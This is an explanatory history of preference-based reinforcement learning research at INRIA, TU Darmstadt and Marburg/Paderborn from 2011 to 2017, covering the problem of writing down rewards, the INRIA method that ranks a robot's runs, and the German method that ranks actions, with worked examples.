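# Preference-based reinforcement learning at Darmstadt, Paderborn and INRIA, 2011 to 2017

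## The problem of specifying rewards, and the groups that replaced them with comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act from comparisons between behaviours, states or actions instead of from numerical rewards. In the simplest case, a person watches a robot attempt a task twice and picks the better attempt, and an algorithm uses many such choices to improve the robot's behaviour. Three connected groups in France and Germany developed the idea between 2011 and 2017: one at the research institute INRIA in Saclay, outside Paris, one at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and one around Eyke Hüllermeier, who taught first in Marburg and later in Paderborn. Most people now encounter the idea as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Riad Akrour, who wrote a doctoral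 thesis on the subject at INRIA, treats the two names as synonyms in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024), and adds that "RLHF" is mostly used in work on large language models.

### Learning from a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. In *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (2013), Akrour's supervisor, Sebag, explained this with a treasure hunt in which only the treasure carries a reward. The robot wanders until it finds the treasure. The algorithm then goes back over the route and gives each step a value based on its distance from the goal. From then on, the robot mostly makes the move with the highest value, but occasionally tries another in case there is a better route. Each new success corrects the values.

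The situations the robot can be in are its states, and the moves open to it are its actions. A policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return. Later rewards usually count for less: the algorithm multiplies a reward that arrives at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because actions can have chance results, the same policy may produce a different trajectory each time, so the usual aim is a policy with the highest expected return, the average over all the runs it might produce:

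$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right], \quad s_0 = s,\; a_t = \pi(s_t)$$

Here π is the policy, s the starting state and r the reward function.

Suppose the treasure is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. A short route reaches it on the third move (t = 2), for a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. But the last move crosses a ledge, and one time in four the robot falls off and gets nothing, so the expected return is 0.75 × 8.1, or about 6.1. A long, safe route always reaches the treasure on the seventh move (t = 6), for a return of 0.9⁶ × 10, or about 5.3, so the robot should take the short route.

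### Why rewards are hard to write down

Some tasks come with a natural reward. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues mention the time people spend waiting for a lift and the distance a robot covers while learning to walk. For other tasks, somebody has to make the numbers up. They cite a study of medical treatment whose designers scored a patient's death at −60, and it is hard to see why −60 would be right and −600 wrong. Football has the same problem to a lesser degree: a corner is worse than a goal and better than a throw-in, but it is unclear by how much.

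The exact values of the rewards matter as well as their order, as the treasure hunt shows. If a fall scores −5 instead of 0, the order of outcomes stays the same: quick success is best, slow success comes next and a fall is worst. But the expected return of the short route drops to about 5.1, below the long route's 5.3, so the best policy is now to take the long route. Akrour lists this sensitivity, where a slight change in the reward causes a large change in behaviour, among the reasons designers often end up tuning rewards by trial and error.

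A reward also has to both define the task and guide the agent while it is still bad at the task. Rewarding a robot only for reaching the treasure defines the task perfectly but gives no help to a robot that has never found it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, and each addition may change which behaviour earns the most reward. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about objectives that influence both the learned behaviour and the progress of learning. Christian Wirth, a doctoral student at Darmstadt, warned in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that badly chosen values may lead to unintended outcomes. In medicine there may be no single right answer, since patients and doctors differ over how much toxicity to accept from an effective drug.

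### Demonstrations as a way round the problem

By 2011 researchers already had well-developed methods for showing an agent what to do instead of specifying a reward. In behavioural cloning, an algorithm learns to copy the actions in recordings of an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, uses the recordings to look for a reward function under which the expert's policy is the best one. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent with that reward.

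The recordings alone don't determine the reward. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag point out in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Algorithms therefore require the expert's actions to beat the alternatives by some margin. They also tend to define the reward as a weighted sum of a few features that a designer chose, such as a car's average speed and how often it leaves the road.

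The INRIA researchers objected to recorded demonstrations mainly because someone has to perform the task close to optimally. Experts can't always do this, especially when they and the robot have different senses and limbs. Akrour later added that demonstrations are useful for automating tasks people already know how to solve, but leave the machine little room to find a new solution.

### What a comparison asks of a person

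A comparison requires much less of the expert (these authors' word for whoever judges, even someone without expertise). The robot makes the attempts, and the expert only has to say which is better. Akrour's profile page at Darmstadt, *Riad Akrour*, describes this as reducing the user to "a mere critic". Akrour and colleagues noted a practical advantage in 2011, which is that the robot can physically carry out every behaviour the expert judges, because it has just done so. Two poor attempts also still make a usable comparison, and Fürnkranz and colleagues contrasted the approach with inverse reinforcement learning on this point.

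Comparing runs is less work for the expert than specifying a reward, but it leaves the algorithm with less information to learn from. A choice between two runs carries at most one bit, whereas an ordinary reward function supplies a number at every step. People also have limited patience, and Akrour and colleagues estimated that a usable method had to work with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings.

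A trajectory preference, a judgement that one whole run is better than another, also does not show which of the many decisions in the run led to that judgement. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and Wirth gives it as the reason preferences are difficult to use in tasks with a sequence of decisions.

In the ledge example, an expert's ranking of the three possible runs (quick success, slow success, fall) does not determine which route to take either, because the choice depends on how much worse a fall is, and a ranking gives only the order. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledged that comparing policies becomes considerably harder without numerical rewards.

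All three groups built on the plausible premise that people find comparing easier than scoring, but they seldom tested it. Most experiments in this field replace the person with a simulated expert, a program that answers from a hidden score. Akrour conceded in 2024 that little is known about how well such programs match real users.

### The groups and what they came from

At INRIA the problem arose in swarm robotics, which tries to get reliable behaviour from large numbers of small, cheap and possibly unreliable robots. Michèle Sebag and Marc Schoenauer worked in a team called TAO, which INRIA shared with the national research centre CNRS and Université Paris-Sud. Akrour started a doctorate with them in November 2010. Most of the usual methods fail for swarms. The computation needed for simulation grows faster than the number of robots, and manufacturing differences between the robots make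 the simulation inaccurate. Demonstration fails because a person can hardly act as one robot in a swarm, and usually nobody knows what the single robot should do. Akrour and colleagues compared the task to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony achieves some goal. A person can still watch the swarm and judge whether its behaviour has improved. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) opened with the same argument a year later. The European Union's Symbrion project, which ran from 2008 to 2013, paid for Akrour's position, and the French research agency ANR contributed through a Franco-Japanese project called Sydinmalas.

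The German work began from theory. Johannes Fürnkranz, professor of knowledge engineering at Darmstadt since 2004, and Hüllermeier had spent years developing preference learning, the part of machine learning that predicts preferences and rankings from examples. According to TU Darmstadt's *Curriculum Vitae* of Fürnkranz, the two ran their first workshop on it together in 2003. Reinforcement learning was a new place to apply it. Existing methods learned either a numerical value for every action or only which action was best. Fürnkranz and colleagues thought that an agent could act well without the numbers, but that knowing only the best action was too little, because it doesn't show which other actions might be worth trying. A ranking of the actions gives more information than the best action alone and less than numerical values. The Germans chose comparisons partly because they already had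 good tools for them, whereas at INRIA the application had ruled out nearly everything else.

The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded most of this work. From 2007 to 2012 it supported Fürnkranz's research on learning from pairwise comparisons, with about €250,000 going to the Darmstadt group. From 2012 to 2014 it funded "Reinforcement Learning with Qualitative Feedback", a joint project by Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier worth about €200,000 to Darmstadt. TU Darmstadt's *Reinforcement Learning with Qualitative Feedback* names games and medicine as the planned case studies. The project was part of a larger DFG programme on autonomous learning, and DFG's *SPP 1527* lists among the programme's other projects one on robot motor skills by Gerhard Neumann and Jan Peters, roboticists in another Darmstadt group. They also contributed to the preference-based research. Peters advised on the 2012 paper,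 and Neumann co-authored *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016), which presented a method for control problems with continuous states and actions that needs no model of how the environment responds to the agent. Neumann was also a referee of Wirth's thesis in 2017.

Hüllermeier was at Marburg from 2007 to 2014 and has been at Paderborn only since 2014, according to Paderborn University's *Prof. Dr. Eyke Hüllermeier*. The papers of 2011 and 2012, with Weiwei Cheng as the Marburg co-author, are therefore Marburg papers, though people often attach Paderborn's name to the whole period. Róbert Busa-Fekete, who later worked with Hüllermeier on comparing whole policies, was also at Marburg in 2013. Hüllermeier has since moved to LMU Munich, and DFG's *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a project that began in 2026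 with Hüllermeier as coordinator.

### How far this was one school

The two founding papers were both presented at ECML PKDD, the European machine learning conference, held in Athens from 5 to 9 September 2011. The INRIA team presented a method for ranking a robot's demonstrations (pages 12 to 27 of the proceedings). Cheng, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park presented a method for ranking actions in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011, pages 312 to 327 of the same volume). Neither team had built on the other's work, but they soon read each other's papers, and the longer German paper of 2012 discusses the INRIA method at length.

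Two years later, on 23 September 2013, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz chaired a workshop to try to bring the field together. Sebag was the invited speaker, and the programme included papers by Akrour, Wirth and Busa-Fekete. The announcement, ECML/PKDD's *Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Feedback* (2013), described researchers as pursuing the various departures from numerical reward in "a rather disconnected manner", without a common framework. Fürnkranz was later one of the two external reviewers of Akrour's thesis, *Robust Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014), defended on 30 September 2014. In April 2015 Akrour moved to Peters's laboratory in Darmstadt, but he went to work on hierarchical reinforcement learning, not simply to continue the INRIA line of algorithms. In 2017 Wirth, Akrour, Neumann and Fürnkranz published their survey of the field.

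These groups were a school in the sense that they shared a question and belonged to a small circle of people who reviewed, invited and eventually hired one another. Others worked on the question too. In 2005, Richard Maclin and colleagues had already let users advise a reinforcement learner that one action was better than another, although users also had to specify a minimum size for the difference. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues placed their own work in a wider movement of interactive learning, listing Brochu on visual rendering, Joachims on information retrieval, and Knox, Wilson and Saxena in robotics.

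The researchers never agreed on whether a hidden numerical score underlies people's preferences. If one does, an algorithm can fit a score to the expert's comparisons (a learned utility, which later laboratory papers call a reward model) and then maximise it much as it would any other reward. This approach assumes that any two trajectories can be ranked, which the workshop's organisers thought unnatural when a task has several conflicting goals. Without a hidden score the theory is more general, but standard reinforcement learning techniques lose properties they depend on. The INRIA group fitted a score from the start. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier set out in 2012 to do without one, and allowed for pairs of trajectories that nobody can rank. By 2016 Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann were also estimating a reward function from preferences.

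## Ranking a robot's demonstrations: preference-based policy learning at INRIA, 2011

The INRIA group designed its 2011 method, preference-based policy learning, for robot swarms, which are hard to simulate and hard to train by demonstration. A robot therefore has to learn by moving around in the real world while a person watches.

Without a simulator, the learning algorithm also has less information. A simulator can provide a robot's distance from the nearest wall or from its neighbours, and designers can build a reward from such quantities. A small, cheap robot has only its own sensor readings and motor commands. Akrour and colleagues aimed to build a score for behaviour from those readings and one person's rankings.

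*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to the two founding papers of 2011. Hüllermeier co-authored both the survey and the German paper. The INRIA paper is closer to later practice because its algorithm fits a score to judgements of whole runs and then looks for a policy that scores well.

### The four steps

The algorithm repeats this cycle:

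1. The robot runs a policy in front of the expert for a fixed number of time steps.
2. The expert places the run in a ranking of all the runs seen so far.
3. The algorithm fits a learned utility to the ranking.
4. The robot tries out many new policies on its own, scores each one, and picks the most promising for the next demonstration.

The fourth step is meant to save the expert's time, which is the scarce resource. Most new policies are bad, and the robot uses the learned utility to discard them without asking the expert. The cycle continues until the robot does what the expert wants.

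### Describing a run by what the robot sensed

In the main experiments, a policy was a small neural network whose 121 weights determined how it turned sensor readings into motor commands. Fitting the score directly to these weights is difficult because similar weights don't always produce similar behaviour. As Akrour and colleagues explained in 2012, a small change in the weights may make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle. Everything after that turn can then go differently. The expert judges the behaviour, and a few dozen rankings are too few to learn how the weights produce it.

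Akrour and colleagues instead described each policy by what happened when the robot ran it. At every time step the robot writes down its sensor readings and motor commands as a list of numbers, x. It keeps a collection of typical lists, s₁, s₂ and so on. If x differs from each of them by more than a threshold ε in at least one number, the robot adds x to the collection as the centre of a new cluster. The policy's description μ then gives the share of the run's H time steps that the robot spent in each cluster:

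$$\mu_\pi[i] = \frac{|\{x_h : \|x_h - s_i\|_\infty < \varepsilon\}|}{H}$$

Suppose in a run of 2,000 steps the robot spends 1,200 crossing open floor, 500 with a wall on its right and 300 turning on the spot. The run's description is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). If the robot finds a fourth cluster in a later run, say a corridor with walls on both sides, the earlier run's description becomes (0.6, 0.25, 0.15, 0), with a zero because the robot didn't go there in that run. Old and new runs can therefore be compared however many clusters the robot finds.

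Nobody has to tell the robot what a corridor is or whether corridors are good. The authors called this the behavioural representation. It does not depend on the neural network, so a score learned with one type of controller can also be used to evaluate another.

### Fitting a score to the ranking

The score is a weighted sum of the time shares, J(μ) = w₁μ[1] + w₂μ[2] + …, or ⟨w, μ⟩ for short. To find the weights, Akrour and colleagues used a ranking support vector machine, a standard tool for learning to rank. Number the runs from worst to best, so that run i is better than run j whenever i > j. The machine then solves this problem:

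$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\; \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i>j}\xi_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\mu_i\rangle - \langle w,\mu_j\rangle \ge 1-\xi_{ij},\quad \xi_{ij}\ge 0 \quad\text{for all } i>j$$

Each constraint requires the better run of a pair to score at least 1 more than the worse run. The choice of 1 only sets the scale. The slack term ξᵢⱼ measures how far a pair falls short. It is 0 when the gap is large enough, between 0 and 1 when the order is right but the gap is too small, and above 1 when the order is wrong. The constant C, which was 1 in the experiments, sets the weight of the penalty for falling short. In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues express the same penalty as a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d), where d is the difference between the two scores.

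Many different scores usually agree with a short ranking. The term ½‖w‖² selects one with small weights, so that no cluster gets a large weight unnecessarily.

A full ranking of t runs contains t(t − 1)/2 pairs, so ten runs give 45 constraints. But ranking takes more work than making a single comparison per run. An expert who places a fortieth run among 39 others may need as many as six comparisons, even when choosing them efficiently. In 2012 the group described the expert's task as only comparing each new run with the best one so far.

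In ordinary reinforcement learning, a state's estimated value can only rise as the agent discovers better policies, because it represents the best the agent can achieve from that state. The weights here can also fall, because they depend on how the runs the expert has seen compare with one another. For example, wall-following may have a high weight early in training, when it distinguishes the better runs and most of the others just spin on the spot. That weight may fall once every decent run includes some wall-following.

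### Searching for the next demonstration

The robot now has to find a policy that scores well. It can't calculate how to change its neural network's weights to raise the score, because the score applies to behaviour and no formula connects behaviour to the weights. Akrour and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which works by trial and error. In each round, the robot makes seven randomly altered copies of its current best network, runs them all, and switches to the best copy if it scores higher. The random changes become 1.5 times larger after an improvement and slightly smaller after a failure. In the maze experiment below, the robot did ten rounds before each new demonstration, for a total of 70 runs that the expert never saw.

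The search also has to deal with a gap in the learned utility. A cluster that appears in none of the demonstrations has a weight of 0, so a policy gains nothing by discovering it. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a diversity bonus E to the score, and the search maximises the total:

$$F(\mu) = J_t(\mu) + \alpha_t E_t(\mu), \qquad E_t(\mu) = \min_{u}\, \Delta(\mu,\mu_u)$$

$$\Delta(\mu,\mu') = \frac{a+b-c}{\sqrt{a+c}\,\sqrt{b+c}}$$

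Here a is the number of clusters that only the new policy visits, b the number that only the earlier policy visits, and c the number that both visit. Δ is −1 if the two policies visit exactly the same clusters, and 2 if they visit equally many but share none. Because the minimum is over all earlier demonstrations, a policy has to differ from every one of them to earn a high bonus.

The factor α sets the weight of the bonus. It increases when a demonstration beats the earlier ones, and decreases by a smaller amount when it doesn't. Success therefore leads to more exploration, an idea from evolution strategies, where frequent success is a sign that the search can range more widely.

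The robot chooses the first two demonstrations differently, because there is no ranking yet and random networks usually behave in dull ways that are hard to rank. For the first, it generates a set of random policies and shows the one that spreads its time most evenly over many clusters. For the second, it picks the policy that differs most from the first.

### RiverSwim, a case small enough to work by hand

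Akrour and colleagues analysed their method on a toy problem called RiverSwim, in which a swimmer starts at the left end of a row of positions and has to reach the right end. A policy specifies "left" or "right" for each position. With ten positions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies but only ten different behaviours, because the swimmer goes right until it reaches the first position marked "left", and the policy's choices beyond that point have no effect. The description of a policy here marks the positions visited, so a policy that gets as far as position 5 is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The expert prefers whichever policy gets further.

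Suppose the expert has ranked three policies, which reach positions 2, 5 and 9. The policy reaching 5 has to outscore the policy reaching 2 by at least 1. They differ only in positions 3, 4 and 5, so those three weights must add up to at least 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when each is 1/3. By the same reasoning, positions 6 to 9 get 1/4 each. Positions 1 and 2 get 0 because all three policies visit them, and position 10 gets 0 because none does.

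The three policies therefore score 0, 1 and 2. A policy that reaches position 10 solves the task but also scores 2, because it collects the same weights as the policy that reaches 9, plus a weight of 0 for the last position. Its learned utility is no higher than that of a policy the expert has already seen.

The bonus breaks the tie. The policy reaching 9 is identical to an earlier demonstration, so its bonus is −1. For the policy reaching 10, the nearest demonstration is the one that reaches 9, which gives a = 1, b = 0 and c = 9, and so (1 − 9)/√90, or about −0.84. With any positive α, reaching 10 now beats reaching 9. But α also has to be small enough, as some other candidates show:

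| Furthest position | Score J | Bonus E | Total with α = 1 | Total with α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.5 | −0.63 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| 9 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 2 | −0.84 | 1.16 | −0.11 |

With α = 1, the robot would demonstrate the solution. With α = 2.5, it would show the expert a policy that never leaves the starting position, because that policy differs most from those already ranked. The expert would rank it last and α would fall, so the method can recover, but one demonstration would be wasted.

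Akrour and colleagues proved that the method makes progress on RiverSwim. With N positions, a random change to the best policy so far has a probability of at least 1/(eN) of producing one that gets exactly one position further. For ten positions, this lower bound is about 3.7%. Once such a policy is found, the search chooses it over every policy in the ranking and, if α is small enough, over any policy that falls short of the current best. The proof requires a single direction of improvement, which the robot tasks do not have.

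A year later, the group replaced this bonus with a rule that uses expected utility to choose what to show the expert. According to Wirth and colleagues, most other methods up to 2017 had no separate mechanism for exploring the expert's preferences and relied on randomness in the policy to produce varied runs.

Akrour later returned to an explicit bonus. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) train three neural-network agents at once on a shared learned utility. One agent only maximises the score, and the other two also earn a bonus for visiting states that reveal which agent is acting. They receive it only while their score is at least 90% of the first agent's, a condition that would rule out the swimmer who stays at the start.

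In one of Driss and colleagues' navigation tests, the group of three agents had found the good region after 20 comparisons, while a leading single-agent method was still stuck in a poor one. On a simulated walking task, where the simulated expert answered at random whenever two runs were within 10% of each other, the group reached a return of about 750 and the single agent about 400. With a perfect expert, the two methods performed about equally on such movement tasks. Driss and colleagues suggest that the bonus helps because it gives the expert pairs that are easier to tell apart, although no people took part in their experiments.

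### What the experiments found

The 2011 experiments tested whether the learned utility reduces the expert's work, and whether the behavioural representation and the bonus contribute to the reduction. Although the method was meant for robots without a simulator, Akrour and colleagues ran all the tests in simulation, so that others could reproduce them. A simulated expert did the ranking. All results are averages over 41 runs.

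They compared the full method with several alternatives. "Expert-Only" learned no utility, so the expert had to assess every policy. Novelty search, a method by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, did not use the expert's preferences and always picked the policy least like the earlier ones. Another version fitted the score to the network weights instead of to behaviour, and a fourth started from ordinary random policies.

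The smallest test was a 4 × 4 grid in which the robot had to get from one corner to the opposite corner and stay there. Novelty search found a perfect policy sooner, at about the 20th demonstration, compared with about the 30th for preference-based policy learning. The grid has 4¹⁶ policies, over four billion, but the behavioural representation distinguishes only 6,334 behaviours, few enough that a robot can find the goal just by doing something different each time. However, novelty search does not favour policies near a good solution. In the first 100 demonstrations it found two perfect policies on average, whereas the preference-based method found about 25.

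The maze was harder. The simulated robot had eight infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm in an arena of 6.4 square metres, so most places far from a wall looked the same to it. It had 2,000 time steps to reach a green zone at the other end, which would take about 1,000 by a known route. The simulated expert preferred the run that came closer to the zone or, if both runs arrived, the one that arrived sooner. It declared a tie when the runs differed by less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps.

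Preference-based policy learning reached the zone after 39 demonstrations on average, while Expert-Only needed 140. Novelty search did worse than both, which suggests that it doesn't scale to larger spaces of policies. The version of preference-based policy learning that fitted its score to the network weights did no better than Expert-Only, so needing fewer demonstrations depended on describing policies by their behaviour. The carefully chosen first demonstrations made no difference after the first few steps.

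For the third task, two robots with identical policies had to explore an arena together. The simulated expert counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while the two were close to each other. Most policies score badly because the robots start in random places and wander off separately, and their sensors can hardly tell another robot from an obstacle. The learned utility helped more here than in the maze, cutting the number of demonstrations needed to about a tenth of Expert-Only's. Novelty search did slightly worse than Expert-Only, and the special choice of first demonstrations may have done some harm by the end.

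Thirty-nine is a low number by later standards. In 2024 Akrour estimated that current methods based on deep neural networks need more than 500 judgements, although they tackle larger problems. However, the 39 are demonstrations, not comparisons. If the expert has to keep a full ranking, 39 demonstrations could take up to about 170 comparisons, whereas a search without a learned utility may only need to know whether each new run beats the best one. The maze result would then show that the expert watches far fewer runs but perhaps makes no fewer comparisons. If the expert makes one comparison per run, as the group described in 2012, the method reduces both.

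The method also takes a lot of the robot's time. With 70 unwatched runs before each new demonstration, the maze took around 2,600 runs in total. A simulator can do these runs quickly, but a real robot has to drive every one, and somebody may have to carry it back to the start each time. Wirth and colleagues note that researchers who search for policies in this way often assume that a simulator is available for this reason.

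### Limits of the method

Akrour and colleagues considered the growth in the number of clusters the main limitation. The threshold ε determines how finely the robot distinguishes situations, and the number of clusters rises exponentially with the number of independent ways the readings can vary. If all ten of the robot's readings and commands varied independently, halving ε would multiply the number of clusters by about a thousand (2¹⁰). In practice the readings move together to some extent, and with ε at 0.45 the robot needed fewer than 1,000 clusters. But this setting is coarse enough to group situations that the expert may want to treat differently. Akrour and colleagues planned to vary the precision, using finer clusters only where they were useful.

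The descriptions also depend on the surroundings. In an empty arena the robot's sensor readings are the same at every moment, so there is just one cluster and nothing to learn from. The starting position affects the time shares, and the authors suggested leaving out the first part of each run.

They were also concerned that the expert might like or dislike only a fragment of a run, for example ranking it low because of one collision in an otherwise good attempt. The algorithm receives only the ranking and the time shares, so it may lower the weight of everything else the robot did in that run. Time shares also leave out the order of events, so a robot that finds its partner and then explores can have the same description as one that explores first and finds its partner at the end. The authors proposed treating a run as a collection of fragments, any of which might explain the judgement, and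 repeated the proposal in 2012. Wirth and colleagues count the 2011 method among those that avoid the credit assignment problem by ignoring the order of events.

The simulated expert never forgot a run or made a mistake, so it remained unclear how well the approach would work with a human judge. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tested a successor to the method on a real robot, with a person as the judge. The robot, a small e-puck, had to drive up to another robot, and it succeeded in all five trials after five judgements. The researchers had, however, defined 16 states and five movements by hand instead of letting the robot form its own clusters, and had supplied a model of how the movements change the state. In one trial the person mistakenly preferred a run that spent much less time at the goal, and the researchers concluded that the method had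 to account for such errors.

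## Ranking actions without numerical rewards: preference-based policy iteration at Darmstadt and Marburg, 2011 and 2012

The German researchers' algorithm learned to rank the actions available in a given state from best to worst, whereas the INRIA method ranked complete runs. The German researchers presented their algorithm at the 2011 conference in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. A year later, Fürnkranz and colleagues published a longer version in a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* made up of selected conference papers. This version added a theory of what it means to prefer one policy to another without numerical rewards.

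### From comparing runs to comparing policies

In ordinary reinforcement learning, every trajectory has a return, so any two can be compared. Fürnkranz and colleagues assumed only a partial order, which leaves some pairs of trajectories incomparable, for example when one cancer treatment leaves a smaller tumour and another has milder side effects.

Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If two treatments are equally good, any treatment better than one is also better than the other. But if they are incomparable, a third treatment may be slightly better than the first and still be incomparable with the second.

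A policy gives a probability for each trajectory, but without numerical rewards, policies cannot be compared by their average return. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore used stochastic dominance. When all outcomes can be ranked in a single order, one policy dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to produce that outcome or a better one.

In the treasure hunt described earlier, the short route gives a quick success three times in four and a fall otherwise, while the long route always gives a slow success. The short route is more likely to give a quick success (0.75 against 0), but the long route is more likely to give at least a slow one (1 against 0.75). Neither route dominates the other, so the ranking still doesn't determine which is better.

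For partial orders, Fürnkranz and colleagues adopted a definition that William Massey had proposed in 1987. Write σ for a trajectory and τ ⊒ σ for "τ is at least as good as σ". A policy with trajectory probabilities P dominates one with probabilities P′ if

$$P(\{\tau : \tau \sqsupseteq \sigma\}) \ge P'(\{\tau : \tau \sqsupseteq \sigma\}) \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

Their example has four outcomes. A is the worst, D is the best, and B and C lie in between but cannot be compared with each other.

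| Outcome | Probability, policy 1 | Probability, policy 2 | This or better, policy 1 | This or better, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

"B or better" covers only B and D, since C is not comparable with B. Policy 1 is at least as high in every row, so it dominates.

This definition can also give odd results. Suppose one policy ends in A or D with equal probability, and another ends in B or C with equal probability. Both have a 0.5 probability of reaching "B or better" and of reaching "C or better", but the first has a higher probability of reaching "D or better". The first policy therefore dominates, although it produces the worst outcome half the time and the other never does. Also checking the set {B, C, D}, which contains everything better than A, would prevent this. Massey's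 approach allows such additional checks, and Fürnkranz and colleagues described their own selection as only one reasonable choice.

A policy is optimal in this theory if no other policy dominates it, so many policies can be optimal. An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there. Removing all the optimal policies and repeating the procedure with the rest gives the second-best actions. If the two routes in the treasure hunt are the only policies, both are optimal, and so is the first move of each.

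The learning algorithm doesn't calculate dominance, however. Where there are no numerical rewards, it simulates pairs of runs and counts which action wins more often. This is close to how *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* had defined a preference between actions:

$$a \succ_s b \iff \Pr(\tau_a \sqsupset \tau_b) > \Pr(\tau_b \sqsupset \tau_a)$$

Here τₐ is a random trajectory that starts with action a in state s and then follows the current policy, and ⊐ means "strictly better than". Under this rule, the short route in the treasure hunt wins because it beats the long route in 75% of paired runs. It would win even if a fall destroyed the robot, because the rule ignores how much better or worse an outcome is. The rule can also produce cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

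### The algorithm

The German algorithm modifies approximate policy iteration, which Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr introduced in this form in 2003. The older method works as follows:

1. Pick a sample of states and start with a random policy.
2. In each state, simulate every action several times. Each of these roll-outs begins with the action and then follows the current policy for a limited number of steps.
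3. Average the returns of the roll-outs for each action.
4. If a statistical test shows that one action is better than all the others, save the state and that action as a training example. Otherwise save nothing for this state.
5. Train a classifier on the examples to predict the best action in any state. This classifier is the new policy.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new policy, and stop when it no longer improves.

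The roll-outs show which first move would be best if the agent then followed its current policy. The new policy makes those moves and is the one to be improved in the next round.

Step 4 wastes a lot of simulation. Suppose a car approaching an obstacle can brake firmly, brake hard, coast or accelerate. Either kind of braking avoids the obstacle, and the other two actions cause a crash. The roll-outs clearly show that braking is better, but neither way of braking beats the other, so the older method learns nothing from this state.

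Preference-based policy iteration saves every pair of actions for which the test finds a difference. In the car example that gives four comparisons, because each kind of braking beats both coasting and accelerating. The number of roll-outs stays the same. Comparisons between two poor actions also help the algorithm rank the actions below the best one.

To learn from these comparisons, the algorithm replaces the classifier in step 5 with a label ranker, a program that learns to put a fixed set of labels in order for each new case. Here the cases are states and the labels are actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues used learning by pairwise comparison, a method they had helped to develop earlier. It trains a separate classifier for each pair of actions. Given a state, the classifier for actions i and j produces a number fᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, which counts as a vote for i, and the remainder, fⱼᵢ = 1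 − fᵢⱼ, counts as a vote for j. The ranker then orders the actions by their total votes:

$$F(a_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} f_{ij}$$

Suppose a program can push a cart left, push it right or do nothing. In some state, the classifiers give "left" 0.9 against "nothing" and 0.6 against "right", and they give "nothing" 0.3 against "right". The totals are 1.5 for left, 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 for right and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 for nothing, so the policy pushes left. These totals only rank the actions within one state. Unlike a value function, they don't measure how good the state is.

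With k actions the method needs k(k − 1)/2 classifiers, which is three for three actions and 136 for 17. Training still takes fairly little computation, because each comparison trains only one classifier. The main difficulty is storing the classifiers, and Fürnkranz and colleagues advised against the method when there are very many actions. A motor that can turn at any speed within a range has infinitely many possible actions, so a designer would first have to reduce them to a short list.

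The ranker always produces a complete order, even if the comparisons it learned from left some actions incomparable. This is hard to avoid, because an agent has to act in every state. But the votes then decide trade-offs that the partial order was meant to leave open.

### Balancing a pendulum and driving out of a valley

The first experiments tested whether the additional comparisons lead to better policies on two standard problems. In the inverted pendulum problem, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on it upright, using only the pole's angle and how fast the angle is changing. The researchers counted a policy as successful if it balanced the pole for more than 1,000 steps (100 seconds). In the mountain car problem, a car has to get out of a steep valley by rolling back and forth to build up speed. A policy was successful if it did this in fewer than 75 steps.

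Both problems normally have three actions: full force in either direction, or none. The researchers also divided the same range of forces into 5, 9 and 17 actions, which made a single best action harder to identify because neighbouring forces then had similar effects. They added random noise to every action.

They compared three versions of the algorithm:

- the older method, with a classifier that learns only from states with one clearly best action;
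- a label ranker that learns from those same states, using only the comparisons between the best action and each of the others;
- preference-based policy iteration, with a label ranker that learns from every clear comparison.

The second version was a control. If it had done as well as the full method, the improvement would have come from the label ranker, not the additional comparisons.

For each version of each problem, the researchers tried 75 combinations of settings ten times each, for 750 runs. They varied the number of sample states and the maximum number of roll-outs from 10 to 200, as well as the strictness of the statistical test. As the number of actions grew, the full method had a clearly higher success rate than both alternatives, and it usually needed fewer simulated steps to reach a given rate. The alternatives' best success rates fell as actions were added, while the full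 method's stayed about the same.

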